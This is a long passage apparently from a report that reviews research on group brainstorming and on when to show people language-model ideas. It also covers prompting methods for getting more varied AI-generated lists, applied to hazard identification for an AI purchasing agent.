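Written exchange lets people see each other's ideas without taking turns. In electronic brainstorming, everyone types at once and the software shows them one another's entries. People can ignore these entries while they have ideas of their own and read them when they run out. A constantly scrolling feed makes this harder because it interrupts everyone. A button that shows the entries on request lets each person choose when to look, and the novelty result above supports this design.

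When people write their ideas down, a larger group means more reading for each member rather than a longer wait for a turn. If everybody writes ten ideas, each person has 30 to read in a group of four and 110 in a group of twelve. A larger group also produces more ideas that any one reader would never have had, but people benefit from them only if they read them. *Stimulated by Novelty?* notes that keeping track of other people's input can interfere with thinking, so a large group should probably show each person a few entries at a time.

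Brainwriting does the same thing on paper. In the 6-3-5 version, six people each write three ideas on a sheet in five minutes. They pass the sheets along, read what is there and add three more. After six rounds, or half an hour, the six sheets hold 108 entries, though many will be duplicates. Four engineers would need four rounds and end up with 48 entries.

The method keeps everyone writing, and no two people read the same sheet at the same time. Its weakness is the fixed timing. People have to stop and read every five minutes whether or not they are stuck, much like the timer condition in the fabric experiment. The first exchange also comes after only three ideas, which are likely to be obvious ones. A longer first round would be an easy improvement.

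In the nominal group technique, unlike in a nominal group, the members meet. They begin by writing down ideas silently on their own. Then they go round the table, each reading out one idea at a time, while a facilitator records it and nobody comments. People can add ideas that occur to them as they listen. The group next clarifies what each entry on the list means. Finally, everybody ranks or scores the entries privately, and the facilitator adds up the results.

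People exchange ideas after working alone, and voting privately limits the influence of whoever speaks loudest. In hazard identification, the vote should decide only which entries to deal with first, and low-scoring entries should stay on the list.

### Ten minutes alone, then twenty together

Girotra and colleagues tested a simple version of solo work followed by a meeting. Their participants were 44 students on a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania, all trained in idea generation. They proposed new products for students, either sports and fitness goods or dorm room items.

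In one arrangement, students worked in groups of four for 30 minutes. In the other, they worked alone for 10 minutes and ranked their own ideas, then spent 20 minutes in groups of four, sharing their ideas and looking for more. Every group then had five minutes to agree on its best five ideas. Every student took part in both arrangements, and the researchers varied which came first, so a few unusually inventive people couldn't skew the result.

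A panel of 41 MBA students rated the business value of each idea from 1 to 10, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy the product.

| Measure | Alone, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group of four | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average idea, business value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average idea, purchase intent | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Best five ideas, business value | 6.03 | 5.18 |
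| Best five ideas, purchase intent | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Five ideas the group chose, business value | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| Five ideas the group chose, purchase intent | 4.95 | 4.63 |

Starting alone gave groups 2.4 times as many ideas, which the paper rounds up to "about three times". Girotra and colleagues don't describe removing duplicates, and four people working alone are more likely to write the same thing, so the lead in distinct ideas may be somewhat smaller.

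The groups that started alone also had better ideas on average, which most earlier studies hadn't found. The difference was small on the ten-point scale, but the ratings were so bunched that Girotra and colleagues equate it to about 30 places in a ranking of 100 ideas. The spread of quality didn't differ reliably between the two kinds of group. With more ideas and a better average, the groups that started alone also had clearly better top ideas, by almost a full point.

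The groups that started alone then failed to pick out their best ideas. The five they chose scored about the same as their average idea, so a random draw would have worked nearly as well, and their lead over the other groups in business value disappeared. The correlation between a group's ranking and the judges' was at most 0.18 for groups that started alone and at most 0.10 for groups that worked together throughout, where 1 is perfect agreement. People's rankings of their own ideas before meeting predicted the judges' ratings better than either kind of group ranking. A team that wants to prioritise its list should therefore collect private ratings before discussion starts.

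Girotra and colleagues also tested the old claim that groups do well because members build on each other's ideas. Three coders compared each idea with the one before it and gave a point for each feature they shared: the type of product, the sport or room, and the main benefit. Groups that worked together throughout scored 2.41 out of 3, against 2.20 for the others, so they did build on previous ideas more. This didn't give them more or better ideas, and in one analysis more building was associated with lower quality. However, an improvement on the last idea can get the same score as a weak variation on it. The score also doesn't capture cases where one person's remark prompts another to think of a completely different topic.

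A bigger gap in the design is that nobody worked alone for the full 30 minutes. The experiment shows that ten minutes of solo work is better than none, but not whether the meeting added anything, and a rough calculation suggests it added few ideas. If the 20-minute meetings ran at the same pace as the groups that talked throughout, they produced about 8 ideas, and the 10 solo minutes produced the other 20 or so. At that solo pace, four people who never met would have produced many more ideas than either arrangement, even allowing for duplicates and for slowing down. The meeting would then be worthwhile only if it produced ideas that nobody would have had alone, which this study didn't measure.

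### Going back and forth

The memory model gives a reason to return to solo work after an exchange, since reading supplies new cues and people then need some quiet to use them. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, which uses the same associative-memory approach, recommends alternating solitary and group work, exchanging ideas by writing or computer, and mixing people with different knowledge. It relies on computer simulations in which groups could reach ideas that people working alone were less likely to have. Girotra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which combining solo and group work led to more ideas and more satisfied participants. This evidence doesn't establish how many rounds are worthwhile, or whether a second solo round is better than a longer first one.

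For human partners, the research supports writing alone until the ideas stop coming, reading a small and varied selection of what others wrote, and then writing alone again. The evidence for the first step is much stronger than for the other two, because the many comparisons of nominal and talking groups also support it.

Nearly all of these experiments had students or paid online workers spend 3 to 30 minutes on topics anyone can discuss. In real hazard work, the best time to exchange ideas could be earlier or later. An engineer who has run a purchasing department for ten years may need an hour or more to run out of ideas, so a ten-minute solo round would be too short. Someone who has never seen the purchasing software may have nothing left after five minutes, so it makes sense to show them examples soon.

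## Experiments that show people AI ideas early, late or not at all

When people generate ideas together, the evidence favours writing alone before reading each other's ideas. Since 2025, several experiments have tested whether the same is true when the other ideas come from a language model. Typically, some participants saw AI ideas from the start and others saw them only after doing some work themselves. Most of the experiments also had a group with no AI.

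The results look contradictory. In one experiment, people who wrote their own ideas before seeing the AI's had longer lists. In another, people who saw AI ideas first got higher ratings. In a third, the better order depended on the time limit. None of the experiments tested hazard identification, and nearly all the participants were students or paid online workers.

### How much people write themselves

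The health-claim experiment by Qin and colleagues compared AI-first with human-first work. The late group, which had to write three points before using GPT-4, submitted an average of 5.57 distinct ideas, against 3.87 for the early group. If the order made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 6% of the time (p = 0.063), just above the usual 5% threshold. The late group's counts varied widely (standard deviation 4.3), which suggests that a few very long lists raised the average. The late group also worked longer, so this is weak evidence that writing first makes lists longer.

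The evidence on copying is somewhat better. Qin and colleagues scored how far each person's ideas overlapped with the AI's, and the early group averaged 0.899 against 0.648 for the late group (p = 0.006). These scores look like percentages but aren't. For each idea, the researchers measured its similarity in wording, s, to each of the K suggestions that the person had received, and then combined the results:

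$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_K^2}$$

The score therefore rises with the number of suggestions, even if the ideas are no more similar to any of them. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each suggestion scores 0.6 if there are four suggestions and 0.9 if there are nine. The early group had the AI for the whole session and may well have requested more suggestions, which would explain part of the gap. Copying probably explains some of it too, since people in the late group wrote their first three ideas before they saw any suggestions. Writing first did not make each person's list reliably more diverse.

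### Effort moves from writing to choosing

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) has no group that saw AI ideas late, but it shows how access to an AI affects the ideas people produce themselves. Seventy-five students, nearly all in informatics, had ten minutes to suggest ways of reducing food waste. About half had a button that fetched three ideas at a time from GPT-3.5, and they could copy any of these to their list. The others worked alone.

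Students with the AI wrote a median of 4 ideas themselves, compared with 5 for students without it. Including the suggestions they copied from the AI, their medians rose to 7 ideas and 5 categories of solution, compared with 5 ideas and 3 categories for students without it. Judges also gave higher novelty and value ratings to the ideas AI users picked as their best. But the ideas AI users wrote themselves were not reliably more novel, valuable or varied than those of students who worked alone.

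Several students still felt that the AI had inspired them. Those who felt more inspired tended to have longer joint lists but didn't write more ideas of their own. They may have mistaken the AI's contributions for an improvement in their own thinking.

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* interprets the drop in people's own ideas partly as a shift of effort from generating ideas to selecting them. Students who requested suggestions had to read them and decide which to copy, and one described the task as "less Brainstorming, more likely a reading task". The 37 AI users made 206 requests, or about 17 suggestions each in ten minutes, and copied fewer than 30% of the suggestions. The AI users found the task about as demanding as the other students did.

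Students who made more requests also wrote fewer ideas, with a correlation of −0.42. That fits the explanation, but students who were short of ideas may have asked more often. Other comments, such as "I became lazy", describe free riding.

Whether the shift matters depends on the task. At least 40% of the ideas that AI users picked as their best came from the AI, so selecting was a sensible use of their time for finding a few good ideas. When the task is to list hazards, an engineer can read the AI's suggestions later, but a hazard that only the engineer would have thought of may never reach the list if they spend the hour reading.

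The shift was much larger in an experiment by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*. Teams of three students designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. Teams without AI had written down 3.9 distinct ideas of their own by the end of a 15-minute brainstorm. Teams with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese language model, had 19.8 ideas, but only 1.3 of them were their own. (These counts come from the members' written notes, so they leave out anything that a team discussed but didn't note down.)

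An AI that contributes without being asked can also reduce how much people write. La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, had 96 students propose ideas for their course projects on a shared online board, in groups of up to five. In the live groups, every idea appeared immediately, and in half of these groups GPT-4o added one idea for every three from the students. The other groups worked in rounds and saw one another's ideas only when a round ended. In half of them, an AI added two ideas per round. The first round was therefore a small example of parallel generation, and each later round was a second pass.

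Students in live groups wrote about 0.6 standard deviations fewer ideas when they had an AI, while the AI made no reliable difference for students who worked in rounds. But without an AI, students in rounds already wrote far fewer ideas than students in live groups, and with one, the two arrangements produced about the same number. The lack of a reliable drop in rounds may therefore reflect this lower starting point rather than any protection from the AI's influence. Each of the four conditions also had its own classroom and only about five groups, so differences between the rooms could account for some of the result.

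People who rely on an AI don't always have worse ideas. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026) had 62 students think of unusual uses for everyday objects in four-minute chats, once with another student and once with GPT-4. The ideas were about equally original with either partner. Students who said they had left the work to their partner had less original ideas when the partner was human, but not when it was GPT-4. The pattern with human partners comes from only 20 people, so the contrast needs a larger test.

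### Higher ratings, closer copies

The best result for showing AI ideas first comes from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Momentum Transfer*. They asked 247 adults for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, in two rounds of five to seven minutes each. Early groups saw two or three GPT-4 suggestions before the first round. Late groups saw the same suggestions before the second round, and a control group saw none. Half of the early and late participants saw the label "AI-generated ideas", and the rest saw "Ideas from others".

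Three experts rated the final ideas on a seven-point scale. The early group with the AI label scored highest, at 6.01, and the control group lowest, at 4.94, with the late groups in between. The ideas from the early group with the label were also closest in meaning to the suggestions, with an average distance of 0.59, compared with 0.84 for the control group. Ratings for novelty and usefulness differed between the groups, but ratings for originality did not. Novelty and originality usually mean much the same thing, so the results don't clearly show whether early suggestions made the ideas more unusual.

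Two features of the design favour the early groups. They could use the suggestions in both rounds, while the late groups had them for only one. The suggestions were also a selected sample. Fan and colleagues edited out factual errors and had the suggestions rated for creativity beforehand, and the average rating was 5.3 out of 7. If the experts used the scale the same way, a participant could have beaten the average control participant just by submitting one of them.

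Fan and colleagues describe a "pivot" in the late groups, whose ratings rose by up to 0.88 points between rounds while the control group's rose by 0.14. They interpret this as a move towards more divergent thinking. However, by their own distance measure, the late groups' ideas moved 0.23 closer to the AI's suggestions in the second round, so people who wrote first were apparently still drawn to the AI's ideas when they saw them. Their ideas ended up less close to the AI's than the early groups' ideas did, perhaps because they had less time.

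People who knew that the suggestions came from an AI followed them more closely than people who were shown them as ideas from others. However, 64% of the second group guessed the source, so hiding it from a review team is unlikely to work for long. Hiding it would also make the list harder to audit.

*Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) also found that free use of AI gave the best immediate results, in an experiment where 196 university students had to improve a product. Students who used ChatGPT however they liked had more creative solutions than students without AI. They also did better than students who had to generate ideas first and then use ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. The students who thought first did no better than those without AI.

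### Ten minutes or thirty

Time pressure is one reason for the AI to go first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 online participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. The task is closer to analysing evidence than to brainstorming, but hazard analysts do something similar when they work through a system's documentation.

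Some participants had 10 minutes and others 30. Within each time limit, different participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the session, the last third, all of it or none of it. Their essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot early averaged 3.80 points, and those who had it late averaged 1.86. The late group did no better than the group without a chatbot, which averaged 2.75. They had the chatbot for only the last three minutes and twenty seconds, while they were also trying to finish the essay, and 38% of them reported that they couldn't use it effectively.

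With 30 minutes, the order reversed. Essays from the late group averaged 5.77 and those from the group without a chatbot 5.76, against 4.51 for early access and 4.71 for continuous access. Zhi and colleagues describe this as an impairment from having the AI at the start. That is too strong, because none of these differences was statistically reliable. The experiment does establish that the effect of timing depends on the time available. The extra 20 minutes added 3.9 points for people with late access but only 0.7 for people with early access.

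The most relevant result for a joint list is how many arguments people made that the chatbot had not supplied. People with late access made 1.8 more of these on average with the longer time limit than with the shorter one, and people without a chatbot made 2.1 more. People who started with the chatbot mostly didn't use the extra time to add arguments of their own. Those with early access made 0.3 more, and those with continuous access 0.1 more.

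Late access also had an advantage over no access in the 30-minute session. Both groups made about the same number of arguments, but the late group's were less one-sided. Eight participants who had argued only against the settlement added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour of it once they had the chatbot. This suggests that engineers could use the AI after writing their own list, to look for hazards in parts of the system they have neglected.

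### Before or after the team chooses

Huang and colleagues gave 148 teams 15 minutes to brainstorm, 15 to select and develop their best ideas, and 10 to check the result. Early teams had the AI during the brainstorm but could still write their own ideas before consulting it, so "early" here doesn't mean AI-first. Late teams had it only during selection. Other teams had it throughout, not at all, or during the brainstorm with a warning against relying on it.

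Four raters with industry experience gave the early teams' proposals an average of 4.88, compared with 4.52 for the late teams and 4.39 for teams without AI. Teams with continuous access did as well as early teams. Late access produced no reliable gain in the average rating, though the late teams used the AI for 15 minutes, as long as the early teams did, and asked it nearly as many questions.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of ideas a team can choose from. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a team keeps its best two, those two average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean when chosen from 4 ideas and 1.64 when chosen from 20. Given the spread of quality in their experiment, they calculate that choosing from 20 ideas instead of 4 would raise the average rating by 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 they observed between early teams and teams without AI. But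 the calculation assumes that teams pick out their best ideas perfectly, and the groups that Girotra and colleagues studied chose little better than at random.

Teams given the AI late used it to start a new search. During selection, 29% of their questions were requests for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had the AI throughout. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. Only 11% of the earlier ideas they had written themselves reached the final submission, compared with 32% in teams without AI.

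Writing first preserves people's ideas only if those ideas stay on the list after people see the AI's. The engineers should save their own hazards before they open the AI's, then add the AI's hazards without replacing any of their own.

Late suggestions were also more likely to be submitted without team review. Each team member had a private chat with the AI, and 9.6% of the AI's suggestions in late teams went into the submission without appearing in the team's shared chat, compared with 3.9% in early teams. In a hazard list, only one engineer would have read such entries.

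The ratings measure the average proposal, which is only part of what matters to a hazard team. Adding a bonus of 0.1 points per proposal is enough to put late access reliably ahead of no access. Late access also raised the rating of a team's best proposal by 0.43 points compared with no AI. A hazard list fails when it leaves out a hazard, so a late AI pass is more useful for this task than the average ratings suggest, provided that somebody checks the additions.

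### Ownership, memory and later work

People who start with the AI feel less responsible for the result. Qin and colleagues asked participants about this on seven-point scales. The late group scored 4.99 for ownership of the ideas and the early group 3.97. The late group also felt more in control and gave themselves more credit and the AI less. Over the session, the early group's confidence in their own creativity fell from 5.09 to 4.63, while the late group's hardly changed.

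Qin and colleagues also argue that feelings of control and ownership improved the late group's ideas. Their statistical model fits that account, but they measured these feelings after the task, so people may have felt more ownership simply because they had written more of the list themselves. The food waste experiment supports this simpler explanation, since the students' sense of responsibility closely tracked the share of the list they had written (a correlation of 0.71). None of the AI users claimed full responsibility for their list. Somebody has to answer for a hazard list, so a sense of responsibility matters even if ownership doesn't improve the ideas.

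Starting with the AI may also leave people knowing less about the material. In the 30-minute sessions of the water contamination experiment, participants without a chatbot could summarise about 3.0 of the seven documents from memory, compared with 2.6 for those with late access, 2.2 for those with early access and 2.0 for those with continuous access. The difference between the early-access group and the group without a chatbot was not quite statistically significant. Participants' assessments of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they are unlikely to notice such a loss.

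The clearest evidence for thinking first comes from how people perform later without AI. Wong and Qiu then asked all their students to invent a product without any help. Students who had used ChatGPT freely did no better than those who had never had it. Students who had thought before using ChatGPT did better than both groups, although they had shown no advantage while it was available.

Wong and Qiu attribute part of this advantage to the think-first students working with ChatGPT to improve their own ideas, while the students who used it freely mostly told it to produce the solution. The think-first group also received guidance on how to use ChatGPT, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that guidance from the effect of thinking first. Later skill should matter to a team that reviews a new agent every month, though it may not matter to one that reviews a single system and then disbands.

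### Why the verdicts differ

The table lists the timing experiments alongside those that compared AI with no AI. "Held back" covers several delays: until people had written three ideas, until the second of two rounds, until the last third of the session, until the team began to select, or until the end of a round.

| Experiment | People and model | Measure | No AI | AI early, throughout or on demand | AI held back |
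|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 60, GPT-4 | Distinct ideas on the joint list | – | 3.87 | 5.57 |
| Fan and colleagues | 247, GPT-4 | Expert rating of the final idea | 4.94 | 6.01 (labelled as AI) | In between |
| Zhi and colleagues, 10 minutes | 393 in both time limits, GPT-4o | Essay score | 2.75 | 3.80 | 1.86 |
| Zhi and colleagues, 30 minutes | As above | Essay score | 5.76 | 4.51 | 5.77 |
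| Huang and colleagues | 444 in 148 teams, DeepSeek V3.2 | Expert rating of the average proposal | 4.39 | 4.88 | 4.52 |
| Wong and Qiu, with AI | 196, ChatGPT | Creativity of the solution | Lower | Highest | Lower |
| Wong and Qiu, afterwards | As above | Creativity without help | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* | 75, GPT-3.5 | Own ideas (median) | 5 | 4 | – |
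| As above | As above | Ideas on the joint list (median) | 5 | 7 | – |
| As above | As above | Categories on the joint list (median) | 3 | 5 | – |
| La Scala and colleagues | 96, GPT-4o | Students' own ideas | Highest in live groups | Fewer in live groups | No reliable change in rounds |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Early access to AI did best in the experiments where experts rated finished ideas, because raters scored an idea regardless of whether a person or the AI came up with it. People tended to contribute less of their own when they worked with an AI, most clearly when they had it from the start. Neither measure captures coverage. The closest evidence for that is a joint list with more categories, like the one in the food waste experiment, but no experiment in the table reports the number of categories for both AI-first and human-first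 work.

The studies also differ in how much people could still do once the AI ideas arrived. Qin and colleagues' late group could still add as many AI ideas as it liked. The late group in the ten-minute essay task had almost no time to add anything, and Huang and colleagues' late teams got the AI after the brainstorm was over. Huang and colleagues argue that whether AI ideas arrive before the team narrows its list matters more than how much time has passed. This reconciles their result with Qin and colleagues', since both of Qin's groups saw the AI before any selection. It doesn't obviously explain the reversal between 10 and 30 minutes in the essay task, which had no separate selection stage.

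Some of these results may depend on who scores the work. Huang and colleagues also had ten language models score the proposals. Like the human raters, the models gave higher scores to proposals written with AI access. But the models' scores showed no difference between early and late access, while the human raters' scores differed by 0.59 standard deviations. A company testing the different orders itself should therefore not leave the scoring to an AI. Using an AI to count valid arguments is safer. Zhi and colleagues had a language model check essays against a fixed list of them, and on a sample of 100 participants it matched a human grader about 95% of the time.

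### When AI-first did better

Time pressure is the reason for reading AI ideas first that has the most direct support, which comes from the ten-minute essays. If the four engineers had only ten minutes before a release decision, they would do well to read the AI's list first. But they have an afternoon, which is longer than participants had in any of these experiments.

AI-first also looks better when the goal is one good idea and its source doesn't matter. Free use of ChatGPT and early suggestions both led to higher ratings than holding the AI back. That goal fits a researcher looking for one promising study better than a team listing hazards. The ratings also don't measure similarity across teams, and many teams using the same model may end up with similar lists.

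There is less evidence for the common advice that beginners should see AI ideas first. Fan and colleagues first measured participants' fluency by asking them to list unusual uses for a brick. In the early groups, each additional use a person listed was associated with a final rating 0.12 to 0.16 points higher, while fluency made no difference in the control group. People who were already good at producing ideas therefore gained more from the AI's suggestions. Fan and colleagues still recommend early suggestions for less creative users, which doesn't follow from this result.

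Knowledge of the subject may have a different effect from fluency. A 2025 meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, cited in the food waste study, found that working with an AI helped most when people were not experts in the field. The meta-analysis compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show whether people should see AI ideas before or after thinking of their own either. Still, someone who has never seen purchasing software plausibly has fewer ideas to lose by reading the AI's first than the engineer who ran a purchasing department.

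### Experts and stronger models

None of these experiments varied the order with experienced hazard analysts or alignment researchers. One result suggests experts could respond differently from students. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues, which found that AI helped with design work at the idea stage, but at the implementation stage it helped novices and slowed experts down.

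*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) comes closer to research work. It compared scientific ideas from human-AI teams with ideas from all-human teams. Human judges saw no significant advantage in the human-AI teams' ideas, but repeated revision consistently improved ideas. An AI judge favoured the AI-assisted proposals, which is another reason to have people do the scoring. The study compared types of partner, so it can't show whether the researchers should have written their own ideas before seeing the AI's.

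A further limitation is that the experiments used models ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek V3.2, and AI has improved a great deal since. A stronger model makes the AI's list more valuable, which favours giving it more of the available time. It probably also makes people more inclined to stop adding ideas once they have read the list, which favours having people write their own ideas first.

Govers and colleagues make the recommendation closest to safety work, based on what participants wanted and did in their workshops on the impacts of AI systems. They advise that an AI should give only hints early on, not solutions, and should step in only when people are stuck or have run out of ideas. They did not compare different timings.

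Hemmatian and colleagues' experiment suggests one form such a hint could take. Students who first read highly creative human ideas for one object later had more original ideas for other objects than students who first read GPT-4's ideas. Hemmatian and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and are repeating the experiment with more people. The engineers could try this with little effort by reading a few unusual hazards from a different kind of system, such as a hospital's medication software, before they write their own list. That would show them what a good entry looks like without giving them a hazard to copy.

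## Getting a varied list from the AI

Simply asking the AI for a list of hazards works poorly, whichever order a team chooses. If the four engineers pasted a description of the purchasing agent into a chat and asked for thirty hazards, they would probably get thirty plausible entries clustered around a few themes, and a second chat would mostly repeat those themes.

The lack of variety is easy to miss because the individual ideas are good. In the comparison by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's product ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10%. Better wording doesn't explain the difference, because customers' interest in buying the students' ideas barely changed when GPT-4 rewrote them in its own style.

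But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. Pairs of its ideas had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.41, compared with 0.22 for pairs of student ideas. Wording can distort this measure, so Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas, measured again, and found that at least 80% of the gap remained. They also reanalysed data from three other research teams, and the AI's ideas were less varied than people's in every comparison.

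A product team may not lose much by this, because customers were less interested in buying a student's product idea the more it differed from GPT-4's closest idea. There is no reason to expect the same pattern with hazards, since a failure that no AI lists can be just as deadly as any other.

### Why the ideas are alike

*Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) traces the lack of variety to two causes, one of which is fixation within a session, which also affects people. A language model produces each word from the text before it, so an early idea for a device that tracks progress makes further ideas for tracking devices more likely. Training probably adds to this, because developers adjust models to people's ratings, and raters tend to prefer familiar answers.

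The other cause is that every session with a model draws on the same body of knowledge, merged in training from millions of people. Ten people each know a different small part of what there is to know, so they start from different places. Running ten sessions is therefore more like asking one colleague the same question ten times, with each answer forgotten before the next, than like asking ten colleagues.

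In Deng and colleagues' first study, 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, with their earlier ideas in view. The researchers classified each idea by fitness context, need and product form. Portable dumbbells, for example, combined strength, convenience and traditional equipment. People's 990 ideas covered 206 different combinations, and GPT-4o's covered 88.

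Separate AI sessions overlapped more in their ideas than separate people did. The first ideas of ten people covered 9.2 combinations on average, while the first ideas of ten sessions covered 5.9. A single session was about as varied as a single person, so fixation doesn't explain the gap.

The second study gave each session the first idea from a different person and asked for nine more. Ten sessions covered 38.2 combinations whether or not they started with a human idea. An engineer who starts the AI with one hazard of their own is therefore unlikely to get a more varied list.

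### Prompts that help

The third study assigned each session a persona, a character whose point of view the model should adopt. Some personas were entrepreneurs from the fitness industry, and others were ordinary people drawn at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The fourth study used a chain-of-thought prompt, which makes the model work in steps. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then described each idea.

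| Who wrote the ideas | Combinations per 100 ideas | New categories per idea within a session |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.7 | 1.04 |
| People, working in steps | 59.8 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 39.2 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o, entrepreneur personas | 50.4 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 57.0 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, working in steps | 55.5 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas and steps | 65.4 | 1.09 |

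Giving the AI ordinary personas made its sessions differ more from one another but made the ideas within each session more repetitive. Having it work in steps fixed the repetition. With both methods, the AI outperformed people by about 10% in pools of 100 ideas and by 26% in pools of 830.

One reason for caution about that result is that GPT-4o also sorted the ideas into categories. Another is that the model wrote all ten ideas at once in the step-by-step sessions. When Deng and colleagues had it write them one at a time, the steps added less to what personas had already achieved. Nobody rated the quality of the ideas, so a hazard list made this way might contain more entries that aren't real hazards.

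Dong and Yakura (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about personas in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people for metaphors describing experiences such as a boring class. They then built a persona from each writer's age, education, income, native language and similar details, and ran the personas on three models. Every AI pool was less varied than every human pool. The most varied AI pool, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75% of the diversity of unaided writers.

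The kind of persona may explain the disagreement. Age and income suggest little about what a person knows, but one persona in the study by Deng and colleagues was an award-winning ink chemist, which suggests specific knowledge. This is a guess, since the tasks and the measures of diversity also differed. If it is right, the engineers should choose personas for what they would notice, such as a supplier's accounts clerk, an auditor, or a warehouse manager on the night shift.

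Terwiesch and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on GPT-4o. Their diversity score is one minus the average similarity.

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.773 |
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| A new solution to a need that a student had identified | 0.739 |
| A random constraint, such as "must fold flat" | 0.735 |
| Working in steps | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
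| Plain prompt | 0.679 |
| Making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| A separate session for every idea | 0.452 |

The sonnets hardly helped, so the variation probably has to be relevant to the task. For the purchasing agent, one constraint might be that the failure involves no attacker, and another might be that nobody notices it for a month.

Separate runs alone are not enough to get a varied list (see the last row). When a session produces only one idea, it is usually the most typical one, so a hundred such sessions produce mostly typical ideas. Each run should therefore produce a batch of ideas and begin from a different starting point.

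Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of them had the same supposedly novel features, especially scents. Refinement worked better in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where two GPT-4 agents that revised an idea through rounds of feedback produced more novel ideas than one agent or pairs of people. But the study rated ideas one at a time and did not measure how varied they were as a set. Rounds of feedback look more useful for improving one research proposal than for adding variety to a hazard list.

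The easiest effective method may be to have the model plan before it writes. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, a model first proposed five broad directions for a task, then wrote 30 ideas in each, having been told to make them stand out from other likely answers. The tasks were slogans, short stories and uses for everyday objects. On average, seven or eight of these ideas were spread as widely across themes as all 150 ideas from a plain prompt. The engineers could ask for directions first and add one for any part of the purchasing agent that the model left out.

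### Several models and many ideas

Newer models have tended to give more varied ideas, though not consistently. On the same diversity score, GPT-4 from March 2023 reached 0.585 and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 reached 0.756. But o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.495, largely because it kept proposing desk organisers.

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled ideas from four companies' models. The pool scored 0.763, which was not reliably different from the students' 0.773. It scored only slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo alone, so most of the benefit came from including good models. Pooling is still sensible, because a team can't know beforehand which model will keep repeating one kind of idea, such as desk organisers.

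Models from different companies also share tendencies. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that their ideas leaned heavily towards digital technology. Better prompts made individual ideas less common, but the models' ideas as a whole remained alike. Asking models from three vendors is therefore not equivalent to asking three independent experts.

Most of these figures come from models weaker than today's best, so the gap may now be smaller. A team can check its own model by running the same prompt in five fresh sessions and counting the hazards that appear in most of them.

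Another approach is to ask the AI for more ideas. For each of the 200 student ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues found the closest GPT-4o idea and measured the distance to it. The average distance was 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas and 0.478 with 1,000. Coverage was still improving at 1,000, but ten times as many ideas had shortened the average distance by only an eighth. The student idea that was hardest to match is the closest equivalent to a hazard an AI would leave out, and its distance fell by only 7%, from 0.762 to 0.711.

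Generating 1,000 hazards with an AI takes almost no effort, but one engineer would need 25 hours to check them all at a minute and a half each.

### When many analysts ask the same model

When analysts all use the same model, each can benefit even as the profession as a whole does worse. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI tools were more productive but that the range of topics across science narrowed. An AI's suggestion might help one alignment researcher, but a field whose researchers all pursued the same suggestion would neglect other ideas.

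Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how the loss grows. Let x be the share of people who use the AI. D<sub>H</sub> is the average difference between two unaided answers, D<sub>A</sub> between two AI-assisted answers, and D<sub>HA</sub> between one of each. Two answers drawn at random then differ on average by:

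$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}$$

Suppose two unaided answers differ by 0.8 on average, two assisted answers by 0.3, and an unaided and an assisted answer by 0.8. If a tenth of analysts use the AI, the average difference across all pairs falls only from 0.80 to 0.795. It falls to 0.675 when half use the AI and to 0.30 when everyone does. The first users barely reduce diversity, so there is little warning of the larger drop that follows. If assisted answers instead differ from unaided ones by 0.9, the first tenth of users raises diversity to about 0.81, because they add ideas that people wouldn't have had.

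The experiment behind the formula covered short stories and hypotheses about odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one. To explain the vanishing stars, the AI repeatedly proposed dark matter. In a side study, three people sorted batches of 20 hypotheses into groups with the same or nearly the same meaning. Batches from unaided people formed 7.5 groups on average, compared with 1.8 for batches taken directly from one model and 7.2 for batches from a mixture of ten models with personas.

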